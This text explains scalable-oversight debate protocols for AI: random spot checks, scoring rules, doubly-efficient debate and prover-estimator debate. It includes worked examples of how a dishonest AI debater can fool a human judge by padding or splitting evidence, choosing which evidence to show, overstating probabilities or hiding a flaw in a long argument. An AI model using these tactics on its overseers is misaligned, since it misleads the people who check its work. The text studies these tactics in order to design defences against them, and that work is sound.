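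A prover who could choose which item to check would pick a sound one, and an opponent who could choose would pick a bad one, which would turn the claim about a share of the items back into a claim about every item. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob draws the items, and they prove that an honest Alice wins even if he ignores the prescribed probabilities. But they assume that the judge is never wrong. If a real judge wrongly rejects 3% of good items, an honest prover loses 3% of the checks on good items when the draws are random. The prover may lose every time if the opponent can choose the items and knows which good ones the judge will reject.

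*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* gives one way to state the requirement on the judge. It assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions from a given distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. This assumption is useful for spot checks only if the questions come from that distribution. A debater who can influence which questions are drawn, or fill the list with questions of a kind the judge tends to get wrong, can push the error rate far above the assumed bound.

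A fair draw is easy to arrange. Each debater submits a sealed number, and the judge adds the two and takes the remainder after dividing by the length of the list. The result is random as long as at least one debater picked at random.

### How many draws it takes

If a share f of a long list is flawed, the probability that k random draws all miss the flaws is

$$(1-f)^k$$

The length of the list doesn't appear in this formula. Fourteen draws are as informative about a million items as about a thousand.

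| Share of items flawed | Draws for a 95% chance of hitting a flaw |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With 20% flawed, the exact chance of a hit in fourteen draws is 95.6%. A useful rule of thumb is three divided by f.

So spot checks need few draws for cumulative cases, where a false conclusion requires many bad items, but very many for conjunctive arguments, where it requires only one. For a chain of 1,000 steps with one false step, the table gives about 3,000 draws. Skipping steps that the judge has already examined reduces this to 950, which is still nearly the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano remark that anyone who can make this many checks doesn't need an elaborate debate, because the debaters could write out their full proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

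Better rules wouldn't avoid this in general. Chen and colleagues cite Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved that no interactive proof works for all computations that consult an oracle. Intuitively, if the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the checker has to check every answer.

#### Testing a stated share

The table is about drawing at least one flawed item, but a prover who claims that only a share of the evidence holds up has already admitted that some items are flawed. If the judge required all fourteen drawn items to pass, a prover who truthfully claimed 90% would lose 77% of the time. So the judge has to count the failures and compare the count with a limit.

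Take a prover who claims 90%, and compare a list where this is true with a list where only 75% of the items hold. These are the exact binomial error rates:

| Draws | Failures allowed | True claim rejected (90% hold) | False claim accepted (75% hold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 13.3% | 22.5% |
| 50 | 8 | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 16 | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Telling 90% from 75% takes many more draws than telling a flawless list from one with 20% flaws, because both lists can produce failures. The number of draws needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If a hundred draws can tell 90% from 75%, telling 90% from 85% equally reliably would take about a thousand.

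A low rate of random mistakes by the judge only slightly narrows the gap between the pass rates. If the judge gets 3% of items wrong in either direction, the pass rates change from 90% and 75% to 87.6% and 73.5%, so the gap shrinks from 15 to 14.1 percentage points.

During training, a single debate doesn't have to settle anything. With one draw per debate, the prover with the better list passes 15 percentage points more often, and training can average over thousands of debates. (Rewarding a pass doesn't yet stop the prover from exaggerating the share, which calls for a scoring rule.)

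#### Items that need a debate of their own

If the judge can't check an item directly, the prover has to support it with a further list, and the chance of catching a lie shrinks at each level. Suppose Alice, the prover, makes a two-thirds claim about 99 items, each item rests on 99 more, and each of those rests on 99 more, with a majority deciding each time. That makes 970,299 items at the bottom. If the top claim is false, a single path of random draws ends at a false item with probability about 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. Fewer than 200 paths give a 95% chance of exposing Alice. If each claim instead required all 99 of its items to hold, the chance for a single path could be as low as 1 in 970,299.

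Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. If asking the judge questions is the only way to learn about human judgement, any procedure needs at least about 50 questions to reach the right verdict on the three-level example 95% of the time.

The savings disappear if the items themselves depend on every one of their steps being correct, like the earlier twenty items that each rested on a long chain. Every level of the breakdown needs its own margin for error.

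### Proofs in which one error shows up everywhere

Random checks can work for mathematical proofs, even though a single error invalidates the proof. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, describes a mathematician who circulates a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to several thousand pages. A computer can rewrite it, without making it much longer, so that a reader needs to look at only about 300 randomly chosen bits. A correct proof always passes this check, while an incorrect one passes with a probability of about 2^−100. Proofs in this form are called probabilistically checkable proofs, and Sudan (2009), in *Probabilistically checkable proofs*, stresses that the method depends on choosing the right format for the proof.

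Telling a prover to repeat every line a thousand times, so that any false line is repeated too, won't make random spot checks reliable. As Arora points out, nothing forces the prover to follow that instruction, and a proof is still wrong if its false line appears only once.

One of the simplest formats that work is a table of sums. The prover writes the proof as a string of bits and records, for every subset of the positions, whether the number of ones in it is odd or even. A string of ten bits gives a table of 1,024 entries. Changing one bit changes the entry for every subset that contains its position, which is 512 entries, or half the table.

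The prover might hand over a table that doesn't come from any string. To test for this, the reader picks two subsets at random and looks up three entries, one for each subset and one for the set of positions in exactly one of them. In a genuine table, the first two entries always add up to the third, counting odd plus odd as even. If a table differs from every genuine table in a share δ of its entries, it fails this test with probability at least δ/2.

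The reader still has to check that the steps of the proof are right. Each step becomes a small equation between bits. Rather than check the equations one at a time, the reader picks a random subset of them and adds them up. If all the equations hold, the total always comes out right. If even one of them fails, the total comes out wrong for half of all subsets. With a second table for products of pairs of bits, the prover has already written down everything needed to work out the total, so the reader only has to look up a few entries. (These tables are enormous. Getting the same effect with a proof of reasonable length was the hard part of the theorem.)

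#### Why arguments in ordinary language can't borrow this

Arora cautions journal editors that the proof must be in a formal system such as set theory, because computers don't understand English. Nobody knows how to turn "this trial supports the drug" into equations between bits that capture everything a reader would consider.

Even if someone managed to formalise the structure of an argument and left only the individual judgements to a human, that wouldn't be enough. Say an argument rests on 1,000 judgements, and the prover answers each one and encodes the answers in a table of sums. Random tests can show that the conclusion follows from the prover's answers, but not that the judge would have given the same answers. If one answer is wrong, half the entries in the table are wrong too, so the error is easy to hit. But to recognise it, the judge has to work out what a typical entry should be,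 which means answering about 500 questions instead of one.

Chen and colleagues have a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle, provided the oracle behaves like a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so checking a single random point will almost certainly catch a prover who substitutes a wrong one. They show that a database can be extended to such a polynomial, and consider the protocol a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. A human judge acting as the oracle, though, would have to answer meaningless "questions" that correspond to points between real ones. Li and colleagues think methods of this kind are unlikely to work for human judgement, because they would require something like access to the source code of that judgement. They leave open whether some other structure in how people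 judge could help.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that designers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against judges' occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help a random check find a false step in a chain. If five people judge each of 1,000 steps, the false step accounts for five answers out of 5,000, so a random check still has a one in 1,000 chance of landing on it.

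### Gaming the list

The figures above show how accurately spot checks measure the share of a list that holds up, but not whether that share is relevant to the conclusion. A prover who writes the list can greatly influence that relevance before the first item is drawn.

Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming that everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining the items, such as a majority vote. They also assume that the rule rejects any list for which correct answers about the items would give a wrong answer about the claim, and that people can easily verify that it does. A person may be able to vouch for this when the literature already exists. When the prover writes the list, vouching for it is most of the work of checking the claim. The countermeasures to padding, splitting and selection below mostly adapt practices from surveys, audits and courts, and nobody seems to have tested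 them as rules for AI debate.

**Padding.** A coder has 100 tests for the difficult parts of a program, and only 60 of them hold up. The coder adds 300 tests that only check whether a function runs without crashing, and all of them hold up. Now 360 of the 400 tests hold up, exactly 90%, and the claim passes the hundred-draw test 98% of the time.

The best defence is for someone other than the prover to fix the population beforehand, for example as "every randomised trial of this drug in the public registry as of last January". Li and colleagues' example works this way, since Alice doesn't choose which papers exist. If the items fall into natural groups, the judge can also draw a fixed number from each group. If half the draws come from tests of the difficult parts, the coder's pass rate drops to 80%, no matter how many easy tests there are.

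Many questions have no ready-made population of evidence. For example, there is no registry of reasons to think that a manuscript is a forgery. Where a population does exist, the debaters will disagree about what belongs in it, such as whether a trial at half the usual dose counts. The population may also already be skewed, because researchers are more likely to publish favorable results.

A prover can raise the share of sound evidence by splitting sound studies into more items than unsound ones. Suppose five out of ten studies are sound, and the prover lists nine measurements from each sound study and one from each unsound study. Then 45 of the 50 items are sound, which is 90% again, even though half the studies are unsound.

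Here the judge should weight the draws by first drawing a study and then a measurement within it. Half the draws then land on an unsound study. If nobody has grouped the items, the judge can check for splitting by drawing pairs of items and asking whether both come from the same study. In this list 15% of pairs do, so twenty pairs have a 96% chance of including at least one. Items from separate studies can still be wrong together because they share an origin, which is a harder problem than splitting.

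Li and colleagues have published a method for weighted draws, which sets the probability of drawing each item by how much the conclusion depends on it. In the earlier list, nineteen items have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and one has a ratio of 544. The conclusion can't be false unless the strong item is bad, since losing all nineteen weak ones would still leave the odds above even. Their method would therefore draw the strong item every time, while an unweighted draw would pick it one time in twenty. But if the prover supplies the weights, the opponent must be able to dispute them, and a judge who can tell whether a measurement took place may have no idea whether its likelihood ratio is 544 or 5.

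Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers, including "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence", substantially outweigh its value as proof. Lawyers use "cumulative" for evidence that repeats what other evidence already shows, so the rule isn't aimed at cumulative cases in the philosophers' sense. The rule favors admitting evidence, which makes sense in a courtroom. A fifth eyewitness to the same event wastes time and might impress the jury too much, but the jurors can still hear that all five watched from the same window.

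A repeated item does more harm to a share claim, because it changes the percentage and takes up draws that could have gone to other items. So a debate needs a stricter rule on repetition than Rule 403, but it doesn't need to exclude anything. A second witness usually adds a little information, and a judge who groups both witnesses under a single weight keeps some of it without letting the prover multiply it. Rule 403 also relies on a trial judge who knows what each piece of evidence is for. With 2,000 items, a debate judge would have to rely on the opponent to point out repetitions, or on drawing pairs of items.

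**Selection.** Suppose a drug does nothing, but each trial has a 1 in 20 chance of favouring it by luck. After 200 trials, about ten favour the drug. The prover lists those ten, reports them accurately, and claims that all of them hold up. Every spot check passes, and more checks won't reveal the problem, because they only sample the list and the prover left out the other 190 or so trials.

OpenAI saw something similar in its 2018 experiments with images of handwritten digits, where the judge saw six pixels of an image. The judge's mistakes had no obvious pattern when the pixels were random, but when the debaters chose them, successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, even though every pixel shown was genuine. OpenAI suspected that this happened because debaters could only reveal pixels that weren't black. The honest debater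 therefore couldn't expose a false 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 should be white.

Fixing the population of evidence beforehand also prevents this. If it isn't fixed, the opponent should be able to submit a list of contrary evidence, subject to the same random draws. In the drug example, the opponent lists the 190 other trials, and the judge compares 190 with ten. This works if the opponent knows what the prover left out, which is plausible when both debaters are copies of one system. It helps less when nobody has looked for the missing evidence. The opponent can also pad its list or split items, so the weighting rules have to apply to both sides. Comparing counts is rarely enough, either. If the ten trials were large and the 190 were small, someone has to decide how much size matters.

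The items on a list can all be true but irrelevant to the conclusion. For example, a prover arguing that a letter is genuine might list two hundred true facts about the supposed author's life that any forger could have looked up.

Li and colleagues count a paper only if it is correct *and* supports the claim, and the judge checks both for each item drawn. Barnes and Christiano had a different rule for arguments made of true claims that mislead as a whole. Every round includes the extra question of which side's answer to the main question is better, given the answers in that round. A debater who thinks the claims are true but irrelevant can continue the debate on that question instead of on one of the claims.

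For share claims, the question of whether the list supports the conclusion can't just be one more item on the list. If the list doesn't support the conclusion, the argument fails however many items hold, but an even draw from 100 items and this one question would pick the question only about 1% of the time. Li and colleagues' formula gives the question a larger share of the draws. If a false two-thirds claim alone can be caught with a probability of 1/4 per draw, adding the question lowers this to 1/5, with one draw in five going to the question and the rest to the items. If the judge has time, it is simpler to let the opponent demand a debate on relevance every time, on top of the spot checks.

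Checking relevance item by item leaves two gaps. First, an item counts as support however weak it is. American courts treat evidence as relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable, and by that standard a prover could fill a list with items whose likelihood ratio is 1.001. The judge can require a minimum strength, but then has to estimate strengths. Second, it misses evidence that matters only in combination. Each of the two letters with a raised "e" would fail a relevance check on its own, although together they are good evidence of a shared typewriter. In a debate about the whole list, the judge could give credit for the match if a debater pointed it out, but would have to consider how the items fit together, and checking randomly drawn items can't replace that judgment.

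## Stating and scoring probabilities in a debate

Honest debaters are often unsure. If the judge asks whether a trial was sound, they may only be able to answer "probably", so the rules need a way to compare stated probabilities. Barnes and Christiano point out that the simplest method, picking the debater whose probability was closer to the outcome, rewards dishonesty. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues were using at the end of 2019, the winner of the last round won the whole debate. If the last round is about a claim that has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater wins the debate 98% of the time.

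Over a chain of 100 independent steps like this one, the conclusion has a probability of 13% under the honest figures and 99% under the dishonest ones.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule awards points to forecasters based on the probability they stated and what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if stating anything else lowers that expected score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed such rules into a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. A weather forecast can be scored once the weather is known, but in a debate the judge has to supply the outcome, so the rules can score only the claims the judge decides.

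Some scoring rules look reasonable but are not proper. For example, a rule might give a debater a score equal to the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. A debater who believes a claim is 98% likely then expects 0.961 points for saying 98% and 0.980 points for saying 100%, so it exaggerates.

The log score, which is strictly proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability a debater assigned to the outcome that occurred. It is zero or negative, and it falls steeply when the debater was confident and wrong.

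| The claim is | Chance of this | Honest score (98%) | Dishonest score (99.99%) | Honest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| false | 2% | −3.91 | −9.21 | +5.30 |

The honest debater still comes out behind 98% of the time, but only by a little, and the rare win more than makes up for it:

$$0.02 \times 5.30 - 0.98 \times 0.0201 \approx 0.086$$

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. Barnes and Christiano adopted this rule and informally describe the score as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other. The lead is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the same quantity used as an item's weight in a cumulative case.

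Barnes and Christiano also train the debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. Without that change, the log score would not help much, because if the higher total decided the winner, the honest debater would lose every debate in which all the claims turned out true. If the claims were independent and each 98% likely, a debate would need at least 35 of them for the honest debater to be more likely to win than lose.

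The log score has no lower limit, so a debater who says 100% and is wrong loses infinitely many points. A gentler rule charges the squared error: the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. This rule is also strictly proper. If a claim has probability p and a debater states q, the expected extra charge is

$$(q-p)^2$$

The penalty for one claim never exceeds 1, but small lies about near-certain claims raise it very little. Saying 99.99% instead of 98% adds an average of 0.0004 to the penalty.

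Either rule rewards debaters for predicting the judge's verdict, which may differ from the truth. If the judge rejects 3% of true claims and accepts 3% of false ones, a claim that is 98% likely to be true has a 95.1% chance of a favourable verdict, so a debater gets the best expected score by stating 95.1%. The difference does little harm for a single claim, but anyone who multiplies such figures along a chain has to correct for the judge's errors first.

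### Scoring a share claim

Squared error also gives the prover a reason not to exaggerate a share claim, even if the judge draws only one item from the list. Suppose 80% of the items hold up and the prover says 95%. If the drawn item holds, the exaggeration saves the prover 0.0375 compared with an honest statement. If the item fails, it costs an extra 0.2625. The average is

$$0.2 \times 0.2625 - 0.8 \times 0.0375 = 0.0225$$

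which is 0.15 squared, as the formula predicts. So exaggerating loses on average, though it pays off in four debates out of five.

The difference between the two penalties has a standard deviation of 0.12 per item, more than five times the average loss. Someone has to check about 114 items to distinguish the loss from chance by two standard errors (twice the typical random error of an average). Smaller exaggerations take far more checks to detect.

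| Stated share, when 80% is true | Average cost per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | 64 |
| 95% | 0.0225 | 114 |
| 85% | 0.0025 | 1,024 |
| 81% | 0.0001 | 25,600 |

The log score does slightly better on large exaggerations, needing about 80 items for the 95% claim, but about as badly on small ones. As with spot checks, the items can come from different debates, as long as the prover exaggerates consistently.

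Other rewards can easily outweigh a weak incentive like this. Suppose the judge accepts the conclusion whenever the prover states a share of at least 90%, and acceptance is worth one point. A prover whose true share is 80% raises its expected penalty by only 0.01 by saying 90%, and gains the point. Making the lie unprofitable requires multiplying the penalty by more than 100. But then the payoff of an honest prover whose true share is 90% varies between debates with a standard deviation of about 24 points, so the one point for acceptance is hard to detect in the noise. Barnes and Christiano's debaters don't face this conflict, because they are trained only to maximise their score.

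### Answers that depend on each other

Scoring claims one by one can hide what a debater knows about how the claims depend on each other. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a dishonest debater argues that A and B are both true and that together they refute the honest answer. The honest debater has other reasons to be sure that A and B can't both be true, but doesn't know which is false. Each has a marginal probability (its probability taken alone) of 50%. If the honest debater states only these two figures, a judge who multiplies them gives the dishonest argument a 25% chance of being right, even though the honest debater knows the chance is zero.

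The gap remains in longer arguments. In the earlier logic example, each of the 1,024 leaves is 99.9% likely to be true. Multiplying the marginal probabilities gives the argument a 37% chance of being right, even though exactly one leaf is false.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to have both debaters condition their answers: when one debater asks a series of questions, both answer each question assuming that the asker's own earlier answers are correct. The honest debater can then say that A is 50% likely, and that B is 0% likely if A is true. For the 1,024 leaves, the honest debater would give the first leaf a probability of 1,023/1,024, the second 1,022/1,023 if the first is true, and so on down to 1/2 and finally 0, which makes the product zero, as it should be.

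Conditioning alone doesn't defeat an obfuscated argument. The judge still doesn't learn where the flaw is. The last figure means that the final leaf must be false if the other 1,023 are true, but nothing about that leaf shows why. To defend the figure, the honest debater has to show in some other way that the conclusion is false.

Conditioning does help with evidence that counts only in combination, like the two anonymous letters with a raised "e". Given that the first letter has the defect, the second is certain to have it if both came from one typewriter, and has a 1% chance of having it if they came from different ones. The second letter therefore has a likelihood ratio of 100 given the first, though its ratio on its own is 1.

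Conditioning is hard to combine with random spot checks. A judge who draws item 417 from a list would have to assess it assuming the prover is right about the previous 416. Checking the drawn items separately tests only marginal probabilities.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds a protocol around stated probabilities. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge need only limited computing power, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

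In the simplest version, people always agree on the answer to a question. Alice writes out every step of a computation, including her predictions of what people would say wherever the instructions call for human judgement. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The judge makes at most one judgement, however long the computation is. Obfuscated arguments don't work here, because Bob can go through the full text.

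People often disagree, so the stochastic version of the protocol treats a human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Each question then has some probability of being answered yes.

1. Alice claims that the computation answers yes with a probability of at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this.
2. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that matter for it. If the step is a human judgement, this is the share of people who would say yes.
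3. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
4. If the result is no larger than the probability Alice stated, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
5. Bob can now challenge the stated probability, which ends the debate at this step. If he doesn't, they go on to the next step.
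6. After a challenge, the judge samples many human answers to that one question. Alice wins if the share of yeses is close enough to the probability she stated, and Bob wins if it isn't.
7. If Bob never challenges, the last bit decides the debate.

The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions say to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice states that 3/4 of people would find such a flaw in a certain study. If the copies supply 0.4 and 0.9, the sum is 1.3. Its fractional part, 0.3, is below 3/4, so the study is excluded. If the fractional part were 0.8, the study would stay in. If Bob thinks that only half of people would see a flaw, he challenges Alice's claim, and human raters resolve the dispute.

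The random draw, like the draw of items from a list, prevents either debater from choosing the outcome. If Alice could write the bits herself, she could settle every borderline study in her own favour and defend each choice as one many people would have made. With the draw, she controls only the probability, which the judge can measure. Separate copies supply the numbers so that neither side can see the other's before picking its own.

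### How small errors add up

The judge can only test whether a stated probability is roughly right, so Alice can misstate every probability slightly in the same direction. If a chain has 1,000 steps that are each certain to hold, and she lowers each probability by 1/1,000, the calculated chance that the whole chain holds drops from 100% to 37%. In general, errors of about 1/T in each of T steps can change the final answer substantially.

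The protocol therefore needs computations that don't amplify small errors. Let M be the instructions, x the question put to them, O the real distribution of human answers, and O′ any other distribution. M is K-Lipschitz at O if

$$\sup_x \left|P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| < K \sup_z \left|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\right|$$

where z ranges over the judgements M can ask for, and "sup" means the largest value. In words, if no single judgement shifts by more than some small amount, the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. For any computation of T steps, K is at most about T, and the chain comes close to this maximum. (Prover-estimator debate relies on a similar condition, called stability, for breaking claims into subclaims.)

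*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* compares asking for the average of a population's yes-or-no answers with asking whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing a few answers barely moves the average, but changing even one switches the number of yeses between odd and even. The paper describes the second question as almost meaningless when the answers come from people.

For a cumulative case, K depends on how close the verdict is. Suppose the instructions are to ask a different person about each of 1,000 items and go with the majority. If each item has close to a 50% chance of a yes, K is about 25, and it grows with the square root of the number of items. If each has a 60% chance, K is at most 10, however long the list is. The condition therefore favours cases whose support is well above the threshold, which are also the most trustworthy cumulative cases.

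### Guarantees and costs

If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 whatever Bob does, and if it is no, a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest Bob. Most of the uncertainty comes from the computation, which the theorem only requires to be right two times out of three, and the protocol reduces this 2/3 to 3/5. The reward gap between 3/5 and 2/5 is 20 percentage points, and running the debate 65 times and taking the majority gives the right result about 95% of the time.

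The proof bounds the errors that Bob lets through. Here m is 150K, rounded up. The judge rejects a stated probability if it differs from the measured share by 1/(4m) or more. Honest Bob makes his own estimate by predicting human answers, and challenges only if Alice's probability is off by at least 1/(2m). This is twice the judge's tolerance, so he very probably wins when he challenges a large error. If he lets all of Alice's probabilities pass, they are almost certainly within 1/m of the truth. By the K-Lipschitz condition, such errors move the final answer by less than K/m, which is at most 1/150. The rest of the drop from 2/3 to 3/5 allows for unlucky samples.

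| What it costs | Grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing time | K² T log T |
| Judge's time (questions of length l) | K² + l log T |
| Human judgements | K² |

The paper's main achievement is that the number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but the constant factor is enormous. After a challenge, the judge takes 192m² ln 100 samples. With K = 1, this is about 19.9 million human answers to a single question, with a tolerance of a sixth of a percentage point.

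For the majority vote with K = 10, a single challenge would take about two billion answers, while the vote itself would have taken only 1,000. The theorem guarantees savings for long computations only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, and a nearly tied vote doesn't meet that condition. The proof's constants are larger than necessary, but even at two standard errors, measuring a share near 50% to within a sixth of a percentage point would take 360,000 answers.

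A scoring rule wouldn't remove the need for so many answers. The judge could ask one person instead of millions and penalize Alice by the squared error, which would give her the right incentive on average. But misstating a 75% probability by a sixth of a percentage point raises her expected penalty by only about 0.000003 per answer, so training would need roughly a million answers to detect the difference.

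*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a proof of the theorem's correctness that a computer has verified in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. The proof uses slightly different constants and measures running time only by counting requests for human judgement.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate reduces the number of human judgements needed but not the amount of writing, because Alice has to set out every step that a person would need to check. If the researcher only asks whether caffeine helps and leaves the method to Alice, she also has to write the plan and justify each part of it, and Bob can challenge both the plan and the justifications. When people later use the trained system, the two debaters still run the protocol, but without human raters, and users trust Alice's answer if Bob finds nothing to challenge.

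Both debaters must predict human answers very accurately to state and check probabilities as precisely as the protocol requires. The paper acknowledges that this may overestimate AI systems' ability, and leaves open whether a rougher grasp of human judgement would be enough. It also leaves open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions, since the protocol only accounts for disagreement between people.

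A 2024 follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why writing out the argument may be the bigger obstacle. An AI system may use shortcuts it learned in training to solve a problem in a few steps that no person could judge. In theory, there should be a version that people can check and that is not astronomically longer. In practice, that version could still be as long as all the system's training text, which is too long for either debater to write or read.

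Bringing back recursion shortens the text, but it also lets obfuscated arguments back in. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI system can judge, and each takes 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify. If Alice writes the 1,000 AI-judged steps and then expands only the one that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob may not know which of the AI-judged steps is wrong.

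The post proposes letting Bob test whether Alice can solve problems like the ones in her argument. If her argument depends on where the factors of a huge number lie, Bob could multiply two primes he chose and ask her where the factors of the product lie. He knows the answer, so he can show whether she is only guessing. The test works only if Bob can make up similar problems with answers he knows, and the post says that it works in some examples and fails in others.

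## Prover-estimator debate: rules, payoffs and protection against hidden flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for cases where the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but not where the flaw is. The opponent acts as an estimator, who only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses which subclaim to debate next. An estimator who can't locate the flaw can spread its doubt over all the subclaims. The payoffs must ensure that a lying prover doesn't profit when the estimator honestly answers this way.

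### The rules

The two sides start with an agreed rule for combining subclaims into a verdict, such as "the claim is true if most of its subclaims are", and a stability bound ρ, which limits how fragile an argument may be. If no subclaim's probability is off by more than ε, the verdict's probability is off by at most ρε. The payoffs use the fraction r = 1/ρ. The debate described below follows the rules as Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised them in July 2026.

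1. The prover answers the question with yes or no.
2. The estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes.
3. A random draw gives yes with that probability and no otherwise. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives $r^{d+1}$, where d is the depth of the debate.
4. The prover calls the current estimate too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1).
5. The prover breaks the current claim into q subclaims.
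6. The estimator gives a joint distribution, which is a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
7. A random draw picks one combination from that distribution, and the agreed rule turns it into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false). The prover receives $r^k$ × call × (verdict − estimate), where k starts at d and drops by one each time.
8. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with. Its marginal probability becomes the current estimate.
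9. After d rounds of steps 4 to 8, the prover makes a last call and the judge rules on the claim that remains. The prover receives call × (ruling − estimate).

The estimator loses whatever the prover receives. Since r is at most 1, each payoff has ρ times the weight of the one before it, and the judge's ruling has the most weight.

Step 7 tests whether the estimator is consistent. Suppose the estimator calls a claim 40% likely, but then describes the subclaims in a way that implies the claim is 90% likely. A prover who said 40% was too low gains, on average, half a point multiplied by that round's weight.

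In prover-estimator debate, random draws only turn the estimator's probabilities into pretend yes-or-no answers, which the combining rule needs as input. The prover alone chooses which subclaim the debate follows, whereas in random spot checks chance decides which item the judge examines. The prover will choose the subclaim where the estimator seems most mistaken.

Nobody writes out the whole argument in advance. Before the judge rules, a fresh copy of the prover supplies the evidence that the last claim refers to. If that claim is about a table in a study, for example, the copy states what the table contains. As in cross-examination, the copy can't tailor its answer to the debate, because it has seen none of it.

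### Three sound studies

Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and both debaters agree that it does if at least two of the three studies of it are sound. All three are sound, and both debaters know it. The judge can check a single study, so the debate has one level.

For this argument, ρ is 1.5. Overturning the majority takes at least two unsound studies. If each of the three studies is unsound with probability at most ε, the expected number of unsound studies is at most 3ε, so the probability of two or more is at most 1.5ε. That makes r equal to 2/3.

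The prover answers yes. An honest estimator starts with a probability of 100%, so the first draw matches and gives the prover a payoff of (2/3)², or 0.444. The estimator then says all three studies are certainly sound. Every later payoff is zero because there is no error to point out.

If the estimator instead opens at 40%, the prover's expected payoff from the first draw falls to 0.178. The prover calls the estimate too low, and the estimator must then address the three studies. The table gives the prover's expected payoffs for several ways of doing this, assuming the prover always picks the study that the estimator underrates most.

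| What the estimator says about the studies | First draw | Consistency | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are certainly sound | 0.178 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.578 |
| 30% chance that two are unsound, any pair equally likely | 0.178 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.578 |
| 60% chance that two are unsound, any pair equally likely | 0.178 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.578 |
| Two are certainly unsound, any pair equally likely | 0.178 | −0.267 | 0.667 | 0.578 |
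| 60% chance that the first two are unsound | 0.178 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.778 |

The prover gets at least 0.578 however the estimator spreads the error, which is more than it would get if the estimator were honest. If the estimator admits that the studies are sound, it contradicts its opening estimate, and if it doubts them enough to match that estimate, it loses when the judge checks a study. In the fourth row, the estimator wins the consistency round by exaggerating its doubt, then loses more than twice what it won when the judge looks at a study.

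The same bookkeeping works at any depth. Write $e_{d+1}$ for the error in the opening estimate and $e_k$ for the largest error in the marginal probabilities that the estimator gives in round k. An honest prover who knows every answer calls each estimate in the right direction and always continues with the subclaim that has the largest error. Compared with honesty, a lying estimator then gains at most

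$$r^{d+1}e_{d+1}+\sum_{k=1}^{d} r^k(\rho e_k-e_{k+1})-e_1 = -(r^d-r^{d+1})\,e_{d+1}$$

The estimator can use errors about the subclaims to offset an error about the claim, up to a limit set by ρ. But because rρ = 1, any loss it avoids this way in one round returns in the next. These amounts cancel, leaving only the loss from the opening error. In the example, that loss is (0.667 − 0.444) × 0.6, or 0.133, which is the difference between 0.578 and 0.444.

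A prover who answers no in this debate gets a payoff of zero against an honest estimator, because the first draw always comes out yes and the later estimates contain no errors to exploit. The right answer earns 0.444 more than the wrong one, provided that the estimator knows which answer is right, both overall and for each study. The protocol has to work nearly as well when the estimator lacks this knowledge.

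### One flaw among ten subclaims

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but both the reviewer and the person who wrote it would struggle to say where they are.

In a simpler version, the prover claims that the function is correct and breaks this claim into ten subclaims, one for each part of the code, all of which must hold. Both debaters know that exactly one part is wrong, but neither knows which.

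The estimator opens at 0%, so the prover gets nothing from the first draw. The estimator then gives a joint distribution in which exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and each is equally likely to be false. Every combination drawn from this distribution contains a false subclaim, so the verdict is always 0. This matches the opening estimate, so the prover gets nothing from the consistency round either.

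The prover now has to pick a subclaim, each of which the estimator considers 90% likely. Suppose the prover calls that too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

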